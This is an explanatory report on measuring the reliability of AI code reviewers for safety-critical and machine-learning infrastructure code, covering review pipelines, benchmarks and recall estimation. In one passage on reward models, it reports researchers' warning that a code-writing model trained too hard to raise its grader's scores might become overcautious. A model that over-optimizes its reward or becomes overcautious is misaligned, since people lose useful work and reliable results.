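# Reliability of AI-assisted code review for safety-critical and machine learning infrastructure software

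## Code review and the software at issue

Code review is the examination of a proposed change to a program before it joins the project's shared code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) traces the practice to a 1976 paper by Michael Fagan on formal inspections at IBM, which took a team through planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. These inspections could use up to three percent of a project's total effort. Review is now lighter, and *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) repeats the usual definition of it as informal, tool-based and regular.

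In AI-assisted review, a language model does some or all of the reading. A model reviewer is a language model that reads a change and reports defects, usually with access to the rest of the code and to tools for running it. Model reviewers are already common in large companies. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a multinational software company in July and August 2026. They found that 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a change they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves.

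Missed defects do the most harm in safety-critical software, whose failure can injure or kill people, and in machine learning infrastructure, the code that prepares data and trains, evaluates, monitors and serves AI models. This section first describes how an ordinary change is checked and how a check can fail, then what sets these two kinds of software apart.

### One change on its way to users

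On 26 March 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, shipped a small change to Claude Code, its programming tool. Claude writes out its reasoning as it works, and later steps in a session draw on that text. Engineers wanted sessions to resume faster after a long break, so the change was meant to clear the older reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. Citing the company's postmortem, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that a bug repeated the clearing at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

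*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the steps that a change to this tool goes through as of October 2026. The March change may have gone through somewhat different checks, but the kinds of check are standard.

Checking starts on the author's machine. Static analysis examines code by fixed rules or mathematics without running it. One common form, the type checker, would report an error if the new code compared an idle time in minutes with a piece of text. It would not catch code that clears the reasoning too often, because that code is well formed and no rule states how often clearing should happen.

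Tests do run the code, and each one compares the result for a given input with the expected result. A unit test does this for one small part of the program in isolation. For the March change, the obvious unit test would leave a session idle for 61 minutes, resume it, and confirm that the old reasoning was gone. The faulty version passes that test. It might pass even with full coverage, which means that the tests exercise all of the program's statements, branches or conditions. Only a test that continued for a second and third turn would expose the fault. Teams also rerun old tests on new code to catch regressions, which are changes that break something that worked before.

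The author then opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes submitted for checking. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual next steps. Someone decides how urgently the change needs attention and gathers the files it touches, related issues and the history of that part of the code. The reviewer checks the change for faulty logic, departures from the project's standards and new risks, and leaves comments. The author revises, the tests run again, and the cycle repeats until the change is acceptable. On the Claude Code team, model agents review the change first. Several search for bugs in parallel, others vote on whether each finding is real, and the system ranks the confirmed findings by severity. A separate pass covers security. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the change, and a classifier decides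 whether zero, one or two people must approve it.

Before merging a change (adding it to the shared codebase), Claude Code's merge queue repeats the checks with the change applied to the newest version of the code, since two changes that are harmless separately can break something together. New code is released gradually behind a flag, a switch that turns it on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use it first, followed by users who take the latest version, and then those on the stable one.

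If a merged change causes trouble, the team can revert it, as Anthropic did with another Claude Code change that spring. LeadDev reports that on 16 April the company added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool uses. The quality of Claude's code fell measurably, and the company removed the instruction four days later. But somebody has to notice a problem before the team can revert the change, and the March fault was hard to notice. According to Anthropic's postmortem, an unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version outside users had. The bug had already passed multiple human and automated reviews, as well as unit tests.

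A defect that passes every check and reaches use is an escaped defect. A reviewer's recall is the share of the real defects present that it reports, and its precision is the share of its reports that are real defects. Suppose the March pull request had contained four defects, and a reviewer had left five comments, three pointing to real defects and two mistaken. Its recall would be 75% (three of four defects) and its precision 60% (three of five comments). Even with those figures, users could still have been affected if the defect it missed was the repeated clearing.

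How much a reviewer writes does not establish its precision or recall. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports substantive comments on 54% of pull requests with its model reviewer, up from 16% before. That is a large increase in scrutiny, but it does not show what share of the defects the comments covered. Precision is fairly easy to measure because someone can check each comment, but measuring recall requires knowing about the defects that nobody reported.

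Review also differs from audit. A reviewer decides whether one change should merge. An auditor, who should have had no part in writing the code, judges whether the code and the record of its checks are sound, and is accountable for that judgement. For the March change, a reviewer would read the lines that clear the reasoning, while an auditor would also check which tests covered a resumed session and who had read those tests.

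### The two jobs of review

Osmani, Lunt and Wang give code review two purposes, which are to find and fix problems before they ship and to build a shared understanding of the code across the team. Research on human reviewers suggests that the second is a large part of what they deliver. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, the 2013 study that popularised the modern definition, Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed developers at Microsoft and sorted hundreds of their review comments by hand. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing, but the comments concerned defects less than expected. The reviews also spread knowledge, kept teams aware of each other's work and produced alternative solutions.

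A later Microsoft study by Czerwonka and colleagues, cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), found that only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to possible defects. *The End of Code Review* cites the same study to argue that coding agents supersede human inspection. But the 15% is a share of comments, so it doesn't show how many of the defects reviewers catch. Other experiments address that question. And if the more consistent benefit of human review is shared knowledge, a tool that is better at finding bugs does not replace it.

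The two jobs are also hard to separate. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) points out that a reviewer who explains a defect transfers knowledge. When a model finds a fault and an agent fixes it before any colleague looks, the code improves but nobody learns anything. Someone who had read the March pull request would at least have known that Claude Code now discarded reasoning from idle sessions, and would have had a possible cause in mind when users began to complain of forgetfulness.

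There is some evidence, though uneven, that review now does this second job less well. Newman and colleagues asked 322 developers who had worked before AI-written code became common how review had changed. They agreed by 62% to 19% that it now felt less like mentoring, and by 50% to 28% that it was less valuable for learning new ways to code. They split 43% to 38% on whether it had become less useful for maintaining an understanding of the codebase, which is no clear shift. These are perceptions at one company, and nobody tested what the developers knew. One interviewee declined to let his review agent run unattended because reviewing was his main way of following what was happening in the product.

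Claude writes roughly 90% of the code in Claude Code, and according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team that builds it says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. That was probably true of most large codebases before AI. It matters more whether each part of the system still has someone who can explain it, and the need for such a person depends heavily on what the software does.

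### Why these two kinds of software are different

If the March fault occurred in an infusion pump, a routine that should act once after a pause would act on every cycle, and the patient would receive the same dose repeatedly. A team could revert the code within minutes of hearing about the fault, but that would not help the patient. Safety-critical software therefore has to depend more on checks before release than an ordinary product does, because an ordinary product can rely on gradual release and quick repair.

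In fields such as aviation and medical devices, makers of safety-critical software must also give regulators evidence that the software meets its requirements and has been suitably checked. An AI reviewer that finds many bugs is immediately useful to engineers, but whether its output can replace a check required by a safety standard depends on tool qualification, the evidence the standard requires about the tool itself.

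Machine learning infrastructure rarely endangers anyone so directly, but its defects are often silent faults, which give wrong results without a crash or an error message. If the March bug occurred in the program that tests whether a new model can carry out a cyberattack, the model would lose its reasoning at every turn, fail tasks it could otherwise complete, and receive a low score. Its developers would then conclude that it is less dangerous than it is. Similarly, a training program that should skip a damaged file once might instead skip a whole folder on every pass. Training would finish and the model would work fairly well, but its developers would be wrong about what data it had learned from.

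Claude Code had many customers who complained when it went wrong, a protection that such programs lack. Even so, complaints had been building for about two months when Anthropic published its explanation, and two other faulty changes from the same period had made the problem harder to diagnose. A program that tests for dangerous abilities has only a handful of users, who may have no independent idea of what the right score would be. When the code under review helps to train or run the model that reviews it, a fault in the code may also affect the reviewer.

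### How many changes there are to check

These problems would matter less if people could still read every change. Anthropic's main codebase, a single repository separate from the one that holds Claude Code, averaged about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and was reported to receive more than 30,000 a day as of September (Anthropic, 2026). At ten minutes per change, reviewing them all would take about 52 people working eight-hour days at the May rate and at least 625 at the September rate.

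The comparison slightly overstates the growth, because the May number is an average and the September number appears to be the highest single day. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's own chart of daily merges, which shows about 17,000 in early September and a peak of 30,401 on the 9th. The company also moved to a new review system over the summer, so the chart counts pull requests in the earlier bars and the new system's "change requests" in the later ones, and the two may differ in typical size. Even using the lower September figure, merges had grown about sevenfold in little more than three months.

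Using AI for code review does not automatically reduce developers' workload. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began writing code, while 22% said it had become easier. Those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who did not. Newman and colleagues suspect that overload leads developers to use the tools, which is plausible, but there is no sign in the data that the tools had removed the overload.

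The Claude Code team reports a better experience. It aims for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, and it watches reverts and incidents for signs that it has gone too far. From June to September, its merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging evidence about faults that people notice, but weaker evidence about silent ones, because a fault that nobody has found cannot prompt a revert. The number of reverts may also have risen even though the share fell. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted a fifth more changes than before.

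Anyone who sets up automated review at this scale has to find out which defects the reviewer misses, which ones the other checks catch, and whether they miss the same ones. The last question is the easiest to neglect. Suppose 1% of 30,000 daily changes, or 300, contain a serious defect. A reviewer with 80% recall misses 60 of them. If the tests catch 80% of serious defects, including 80% of those the reviewer missed, 12 escape. If the tests instead miss the same 60 defects as the reviewer, all 60 escape, even though each check still catches 80% overall.

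Independence is the degree to which two checks fail for different reasons, so that one catches what the other misses. The March change had passed several reviews and its unit tests, but it contained a bug in the interaction between Claude Code's handling of its context, the interface through which it calls the model, and the model's extended reasoning. Reviewing only the changed lines and testing one component in isolation are both poorly suited to finding such a bug, so more of either would probably not have helped much.

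## How a model reviews code, and which settings to choose

A model reviewer usually gathers context for a change, searches for possible defects, checks each one, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by severity. The stages after the search can raise precision, but they cannot raise recall because they never see the defects that the search missed. They can also lower recall by discarding a real defect. Most settings a team can change affect how widely the reviewer searches or how much it discards.

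### From a change to a list of findings

The simplest input is the diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who trained the reviewer for OpenAI's programming tool Codex, write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that most earlier attempts supplied only the diff and perhaps a little surrounding code. This is the fastest way to review, but it often hides how a change affects the rest of the program. In an example from *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026), a one-line cleanup changes the ending of an internal notification's name from "completed" to "done". The new code compiles and looks harmless, but a separate service listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification.

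A reviewer with access to the repository can search for other uses of the name, but it may find none if the other service's code is in a different repository. The Codex team therefore protects this notification with a written rule in the repository. In OpenAI's tests, reviewers with such rules reported 98% of the violations they were supposed to find, compared with 58.3% for the control. Somebody had already written a rule covering each of those violations, so the 98% is weak evidence of how well reviewers find unforeseen defects. Srikanth also found that broad rules easily created noise, while short ones confined to the relevant code worked better. For an infusion pump, a useful rule might be that no dose may start until the code has confirmed when the last one ended.

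The search for issues often runs in parallel. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its review service of the same name, describes several agents that read the change and the code around it, each looking for a different class of issue. Agents can also differ in what they read. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a reviewer at the company GA technologies. One type of Kleene agent works from the source code alone, another consults outside sources, and another applies the repository's written rules. All start without the conversation history of the agent that called them, which should make them less likely to repeat its assumptions.

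*OpenCodeReview* (2026) points out that reviewing a change that spans many files requires trading speed against a coherent view of the whole. If the work is divided so that two agents each read one side of an interaction, both may miss a fault in how the two sides work together, such as the March bug in Claude Code.

An agent that suspects a defect can run the code to check. For the March bug, it could write and run the missing multi-turn test. A failed test is much better evidence than an argument about what the code seems to do. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged that correct code violated its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. The models' explanations could be persuasive without faithfully justifying the verdict.

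Verification then removes findings that prove false. One method is voting, which the Claude Code team uses. Song (2026) proposes a more active check in *CIVER*, which makes small, repair-like changes to the code to help separate real defects from false alarms. Roughly, a change should make a difference if it alters the true cause of a defect, but not if it alters unrelated code. Such experiments are useful because, as *OpenCodeReview* notes, a model that only rereads its own findings brings the same biases to them.

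Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* documents the strictest version, a deeper review that runs in the cloud. Its agents independently reproduce and verify every finding before reporting it. This should produce few false alarms, but it could miss real defects that are hard to reproduce. For example, a timing fault that appears only on the pump's own processor might never occur on a cloud server, and a reviewer that required reproduction would then leave it out.

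Finally, the system merges duplicates and ranks the findings. Anthropic's service labels each one important, a "nit" (a minor issue), or pre-existing, meaning the change did not introduce it. Pre-existing defects can be a distraction. InfoQ mentions, for example, a reviewer on the Claude Code team that spent most of its effort on old code. In safety-critical software, though, an old defect is as dangerous as a new one, so a team that hides these findings needs another way to handle them.

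After the author fixes what the reviewer found, the review runs again. The developer paddo (2026), summarising Anthropic's account in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, reports that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds overnight, and that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. A cap is sensible because review followed by a fix can make correct code worse, as Imbue (2026) reported for programming tasks in which the code already passed all its tests.

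### What OpenAI learned from building a reviewer

In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code, but Trębacz and colleagues say it was designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for everyday use. People judged the newer reviewer's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff and a default prompt, GPT-5 made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. When the researchers gave it the repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training specifically for code review improved the results further.

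Both kinds of error fell, which matters because instructions that reduce one usually increase the other. Trębacz and colleagues could set the reviewer anywhere from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible, but each step that gained recall lost precision. Better evidence about the code improves both. A team that wants to catch more defects should therefore give the reviewer the repository, a working build and the requirements before asking it for more comments.

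The researchers varied the reviewer's computing budget and counted how many known defects it recovered. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, it recovered a large share of the severe ones, and extra computation mainly reduced false alarms. These results favor light settings, but they may understate the value of extra computation. The known defects came from an earlier reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, so the experiment could not count subtle defects that the earlier reviewer had missed. Extra computation may matter most for finding those.

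OpenAI also keeps the reviewer that developers use separate from the reward model, the automated grader whose scores steer a code-writing model during training. The reward model should catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms are acceptable because no person has to read them. It can also use extra information about the task, so it guesses less about what the code was meant to do. The deployed reviewer works on code whose purpose is often unclear, and developers will ignore it if it is often wrong. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one system for both jobs could fail at both. For example, a code-writing model trained too hard to raise its scores might become overcautious and frustrate users.

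Review of safety-critical code falls between the two. A person has to read the findings, which limits how many false alarms are tolerable. But a missed defect has very serious consequences, and there should be written requirements to check the code against. OpenAI chose its deployed settings for ordinary development, where it accepted "modestly reduced recall" to gain developers' trust.

### Anthropic's Code Review and its figures

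Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, after using it internally for months. During that internal use, the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer found issues in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines, averaging 0.5. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

In one case, the reviewer flagged that a routine-looking one-line change to a production service would break authentication. The engineer said they would not have caught it. In another, while reviewing a change to encryption code in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, the reviewer found an old bug nearby that silently wiped a store of encryption keys at every sync. These cases show that the reviewer can find serious defects that people overlook, but not how often it does.

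The figure of less than 1% covers only the findings that engineers marked as wrong. Engineers may ignore a mistaken comment without marking it, so precision could be lower than 99%. In OpenAI's deployment, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its reviewer's comments. That percentage is also an imperfect measure of precision, since an author may ignore a correct but trivial comment or follow a mistaken one. The two reviewers could have similar precision despite the gap between these numbers. To find out, someone would have to check a random sample of comments from each.

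The figures by size also show that the reviewer finds fewer issues per line in large changes. Half an issue in fewer than 50 lines is more than one per 100 lines, while 7.5 issues in more than 1,000 lines is less than one per 100. Large changes may contain more routine code, or the reviewer may miss more in them, and the published figures are not enough to tell which. Until a team has measured this on its own code, it is safer to keep critical changes small.

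At launch, a review by Anthropic's Code Review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25, and people had to approve the pull requests. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (23 November 2026), Code Review is now generally available, and teams can choose a Quick, Standard or Deep review for each repository. New agents, still in beta, can fix pull requests and approve those that a team's policy allows. Anthropic warns that the system may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

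### When a finding is worth showing

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether to show a finding. Let p be the probability that it is correct, S the saving if it is, V the cost of having a person check it, and F the cost of a false alarm, such as time spent changing code that was fine. The expected benefit of showing the finding is:

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

V applies in full because someone has to check the finding whether or not it is correct. The benefit is zero when p × (S + F) = V + F, so the break-even probability is:

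p = (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose checking a finding costs $20 and a false alarm costs a further $50. If a real defect in an ordinary web application would cost $500 to deal with later, a finding is worth showing when it has at least a 13% chance of being correct. If a defect in an infusion pump would cost $100,000, the threshold drops to 0.07%, or about one in 1,400, and $100,000 is a low estimate for something that could injure a patient. If fixing a typing error saves $10, a comment about it is not worth showing even if it is certainly correct, because checking it costs $20.

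The costs of checking and of false alarms may also be higher for safety-critical code. An engineer might need a test rig to check a finding, and an unnecessary fix might require the team to repeat its formal tests. The break-even probability rises in these cases, but it stays well below 13%:

| Situation | S | V | F | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary application | $500 | $20 | $50 | 13% |
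| Pump, cheap to check | $100,000 | $20 | $50 | 0.07% |
| Pump, check needs a test rig | $100,000 | $1,000 | $50 | 1% |
| Pump, false alarm repeats formal tests | $100,000 | $20 | $5,000 | 5% |

S also depends on what would happen if the reviewer reported nothing. A crash that the next test would expose has a low S, even in pump software. A silent fault in a program that measures whether an AI model is dangerous may have a very high S, because later checks may not reveal it.

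The formula has two weaknesses at such low probabilities. It needs a reliable value of p, but there is little reason to expect a model to distinguish a 0.07% chance from a 0.7% chance. It also treats each finding separately, although a person who has just read 50 false alarms will probably read the next finding less carefully. Trębacz and colleagues put precision ahead of recall largely because developers bypass noisy tools.

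False alarms tire engineers, which is a good reason to limit them, but it does not justify using the everyday threshold of 13% for a pump. Suppose a reviewer has 200 suspicions about the dosing code, each with a 2% chance of being correct. About four are real. Checking all 200 costs $4,000, the false alarms cost another $9,800, and catching the four defects saves $400,000. Even if a tired engineer wrongly dismisses three of the four, the checks save $100,000 and cost less than $14,000. With the 13% threshold, the reviewer would report none of the 200.

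### Choosing the settings

Settings tuned for everyday coding suppress findings that matter in safety-critical code. On GitHub, Codex flags only issues in its two highest priority classes, according to OpenAI's documentation. Anthropic's local review command reports only its most confident findings at low and medium effort, and includes less certain ones at high effort and above. With the narrower settings, a review without comments means only that the reviewer found nothing it considered both likely and serious enough to report.

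For code that could injure someone, a team should start by giving the reviewer the repository and the requirements, and asking it to search broadly and report any plausible way the code could cause harm, even when it is unsure. The team can put uncertain findings on a separate list for a named engineer to work through, so that they do not bury the clear defects in the pull request. Suspicions that the reviewer tries and fails to reproduce should go on this list too. The team can keep its usual reporting threshold for style and other matters that could not hurt anyone.

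Anthropic's service reads a file called REVIEW.md, where a team can redefine what counts as important, require evidence for certain claims, or exclude some files. The suggested exclusions include generated code and copies of outside libraries. Excluding these is reasonable for a website, but both may run inside a medical device, where they need review too. The reviewer also does not look for missing tests unless the team asks it to. As of August 2026, the command on the developer's machine did not read REVIEW.md, so a clean result there did not mean that the reviewer had applied the team's safety rules.

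A team also has to make sure that the review took place. By default, Anthropic's service does not block a merge, even when it finds an important bug. If a review crashes or runs out of time, the service posts no findings and does not retry, and the author can still merge. The service also skips reviews once an organisation reaches its monthly spending limit. By default, the deeper cloud review does not run on changes with more than 500 files or 8,000 changed lines. For critical code, the merge rules should require a completed review of the exact version about to merge and a person's recorded decision on each serious finding.

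These settings can change without any action by the team. On 28 September 2026, GitHub raised its reviewer's default effort from "Lite" to "Balanced" (GitHub, *Copilot code review*, 2026). Repositories that relied on the default moved to Balanced, while those where someone had explicitly chosen Lite kept it. More effort probably improves reviews, but a recall figure measured on the default setting in August would no longer describe the reviewer in October. Teams should choose the level explicitly, record it with the model version and the instructions, and measure again when any of them changes.

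## Measuring how many defects the reviewer misses

To measure recall, a team needs a list of real defects from a source other than the reviewer. It can use a public benchmark, plant defects itself, collect the bugs that caused past incidents, or compare the reviewer's findings with someone else's. None of these lists is complete, and the defects a list omits usually determine whether the recall estimate is too high or too low.

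### Why acceptance figures do not reveal misses

A missed defect produces no comment, so it does not affect the share of comments that developers act on or the share they mark as wrong (under 1% at Anthropic). A reviewer that reported only one obvious crash a month would have perfect precision, however many other defects it missed.

A reviewer can miss most known defects even when most of its comments are useful. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine review systems on 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects, each with one known defect. Model judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. The two systems that found the most defects each found about 33%, but the useful share of their comments differed by 17 percentage points. Some of Gemini's other comments may have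 described real defects that were not on the list, but a team that measured only usefulness would not have known how many of the listed defects it missed.

Developers' reactions are still good evidence about precision. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) collects them daily from public activity on GitHub, and its precision rankings agree with those of expert annotators.

### Public benchmarks

A code review benchmark is a fixed set of pull requests with known defects. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MCR-Bench, which has 2,269 review tasks in five programming languages, with an average of 3.8 rounds of review and revision. A model extracted the defects from human reviewers' comments three times. The researchers kept only the tasks on which all three runs agreed, and two developers then checked each task. The model being tested receives the code changes, any linked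 issues and the discussion so far. It must report each defect and label it as new, still open, resolved or reopened.

Claude Haiku 4.5 found 63.0% of the defects, the highest recall of the seven models, with a precision of 57.9%. GPT-5.2 found 56.1% with a precision of 62.2%, and Gemini 3 Flash found slightly fewer. The other four models found between 34% and 46%.

These figures mostly describe everyday code review. About 65% of the listed defects concern naming, documentation, layout, code structure or missing tests, while security and privacy make up 0.63%. The models did somewhat better on critical defects, finding 52% of them on average, but fewer than 1% of the defects are critical. In later rounds, the discussion given to the model may already describe a defect that is still open, which makes the defect easier to report.

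The larger problem is that the list contains only what human reviewers raised, so a model that finds a real bug they overlooked gets no credit and may lose precision. The researchers also removed pull requests that later turned out to have introduced bugs. This makes the list more complete for the remaining changes, but it excludes bugs known to have escaped review, the ones a team most needs a new reviewer to catch.

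Many benchmarks share this weakness. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that unfiltered human comments are a poor answer key because they include nitpicks that code authors accept for social reasons and omit valid points that a model might raise. Khan and colleagues' survey also criticises poorly calibrated metrics and the limited use of tests that run the code, and recommends comparing a review with several reference answers instead of one.

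A flawed answer key can distort conclusions about how much context to give a reviewer. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) uses human comments on 350 pull requests as its answer key, and all eight models it tested did worse as they received more context. OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, did better with access to the repository. Long inputs may have distracted the models in *SWE-PRBench*, but the scoring may also be partly responsible, since a model gets no credit for using the wider context to find something the human reviewers didn't mention.

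Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench to avoid some of these problems. Its 1,000 public tasks come from 98 open-source projects. About half contain a bug that a human reviewer caught before merging, and the rest contain one that escaped review and that developers fixed later. The researchers traced each escaped bug to the pull request that introduced it. The reviewer being tested gets the repository as it was at the time of the pull request, without later history or open internet access, and is not told that there is a bug. A bug counts as found if one of the reviewer's five highest-ranked comments describes it.

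| Model | MCR-Bench | CR-Bench | CRBugBench, caught before merging | CRBugBench, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.0% | not tested | 43.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.1% | 33.0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | not tested | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | not tested | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | not tested | 79.6% | 64.2% |

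Claude Haiku 4.5's recall in this table ranges from 23% to 63%, depending on the defects and the conditions. GPT-5.2 scored much lower on CR-Bench, where it was given only the changed lines and could not run code. A recall figure therefore means little without a description of the defects and of what the reviewer was given. All ten models on CRBugBench did worse on the escaped bugs, which suggests that bugs people find hard also tend to be hard for models.

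Results on public code may also overstate how well a reviewer performs on private code. Yang and colleagues built another 800 tasks from two very large repositories at one company, and performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in these tasks were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public tasks. That difference explained about a fifth of the drop in performance.

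The researchers checked 40 of CRBugBench's bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable, so a few apparent misses are probably mistakes in the benchmark. The benchmark also includes only escaped bugs that somebody eventually noticed and fixed. Any benchmark of this kind omits undiscovered silent faults in training programs.

### Scores for newer models

Newer models have replaced several of those in the table. Anthropic has released Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 by the time of CRBugBench. Results on that benchmark went out of date quickly. Between February and July 2026, the best score, averaged over both kinds of bug, rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5.

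*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested the Claude 5.5 models on a different task, reviewing 90 agent-written changes to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The models could read the repository and run their own tests.

| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | At medium effort | At high effort |
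|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Even the best setting let through 25 of the 55 wrong changes. The 55 were in the sample because ordinary tests had failed to catch them, so this result does not mean that Opus 5.5 is worse than Opus 5. Some of the acceptances may also have been correct. For 32 of the 55, the stricter test may check for something that the original request did not require, and the request clearly required the tested behaviour in only six cases. The benefit of higher effort is also uncertain once the 32 are excluded.

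Django's code and fixes are public, so the models may have seen them in training. When Shen and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write the official fixes from the problem descriptions alone, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that were not in the descriptions. In reviews that its memory of a fix seemed to influence, it accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% in other reviews. It may have approved changes that resembled the fix it remembered, or those changes may have been harder to judge. A team therefore cannot assume that familiarity with public code inflates a benchmark score.

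### Planting defects

A team can also plant defects, known as seeded defects, in copies of real changes and count how many the reviewer finds. The main advantage of seeded defects is that they can cover failures that have not happened yet. For example, the makers of an infusion pump can write a hundred faulty versions of the dosing code to test whether their reviewer notices dosing errors, without waiting for real overdoses.

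Seeded defects are often too easy to find. A program can easily generate thousands by replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", but each of these faults is confined to a single changed line. In CRBugBench, the odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines. A reviewer that catches every altered comparison may still miss a fault like the one in Claude Code in March, which appeared only over several turns. It is better to model seeded defects on the structure of real failures. For the pump, one could take a routine that should run once after a pause and change it to run on every cycle, with the cause and the effect in different files.

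Even a perfect result leaves some uncertainty. Suppose the reviewer finds all 100 seeded defects, and let m be its true miss rate on defects of this kind. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of finding all 100 is:

(1 − m)^100

With a miss rate of 3%, this is 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. A perfect score would be unlikely but possible. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of m for which the probability is exactly 5%:

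m = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

So the miss rate may still be about 3%. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of defects gives a good approximation. The same method gives these limits:

| Seeded defects | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 5 | 10% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The limit applies only to defects like the seeded ones. It also assumes that each seed is an independent test. If a team plants ten variants of each of ten mistakes, and the reviewer always catches or misses all variants of a mistake together, the team has effectively run only ten tests. A perfect score would then still allow a miss rate of up to 26%.

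### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, a team runs the reviewer on the changes that caused past incidents to see whether it reports the fault. These defects are realistic, and they escaped every check in use at the time.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a replay of this kind. The company examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that its automated Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached production if it had read every change to the codebase.

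Catching a third of these bugs is a valuable improvement, since people had missed all of them. The reviewer's overall recall is probably higher than this, because the sample leaves out every bug that earlier checks caught. But about two thirds of the bugs in the sample would still have reached users, which is a strong reason to keep other checks.

Anthropic does not give the number of incidents, the period they cover or the number of false alarms. The number of incidents matters because a small sample gives an imprecise estimate of recall. If the reviewer caught 10 of 30 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 17% to 53%. The number of false alarms matters because a correct warning may not prevent an incident if it follows dozens of other comments on a pull request.

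Replays can overstate how many defects the reviewer catches in other ways. Someone who knows what went wrong may count a vague comment such as "check the session handling" as a catch, even though it would not have led the author to the fault. The reviewer may also have access to the answer if the repository contains the later fix or the model's training data included a public account of the incident.

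A replay can also underrate a reviewer that was already in use. Bugs that it caught and people fixed never became incidents, so the sample contains only bugs that it missed or that people failed to fix. A new reviewer may then appear better than the old one because the sample consists of the old one's failures. To compare them fairly, a team needs to include bugs that the old reviewer caught.

For machine learning infrastructure, the greatest weakness of testing a reviewer on past incidents is that silent faults rarely cause incidents. Replaying outages may show that the reviewer is good at finding bugs that crash a training program, but it cannot show whether the reviewer would notice that the program trained on the wrong data.

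### Comparing two reviewers

If two reviewers check the same code independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many defects both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

Suppose a model finds 40 real defects, a human finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The model found 20 of the human's 30, which suggests a recall of two thirds. If its 40 findings are two thirds of all the defects, there are 60 in total. The general formula is:

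estimated total = (model's defects × human's defects) / defects found by both

If one reviewer finds 40 defects, another finds 30, and 20 of these are found by both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the reviewers found 50 different defects (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 remain.

The calculation assumes that defects the human finds are no easier for the model to find than other defects. They are usually easier, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the code contains 20 more defects that depend on the timing of the pump's processor, which neither reviewer can observe. The lists and the estimate stay the same, but 30 defects remain undetected instead of 10, and the model's recall is 50% instead of 67%.

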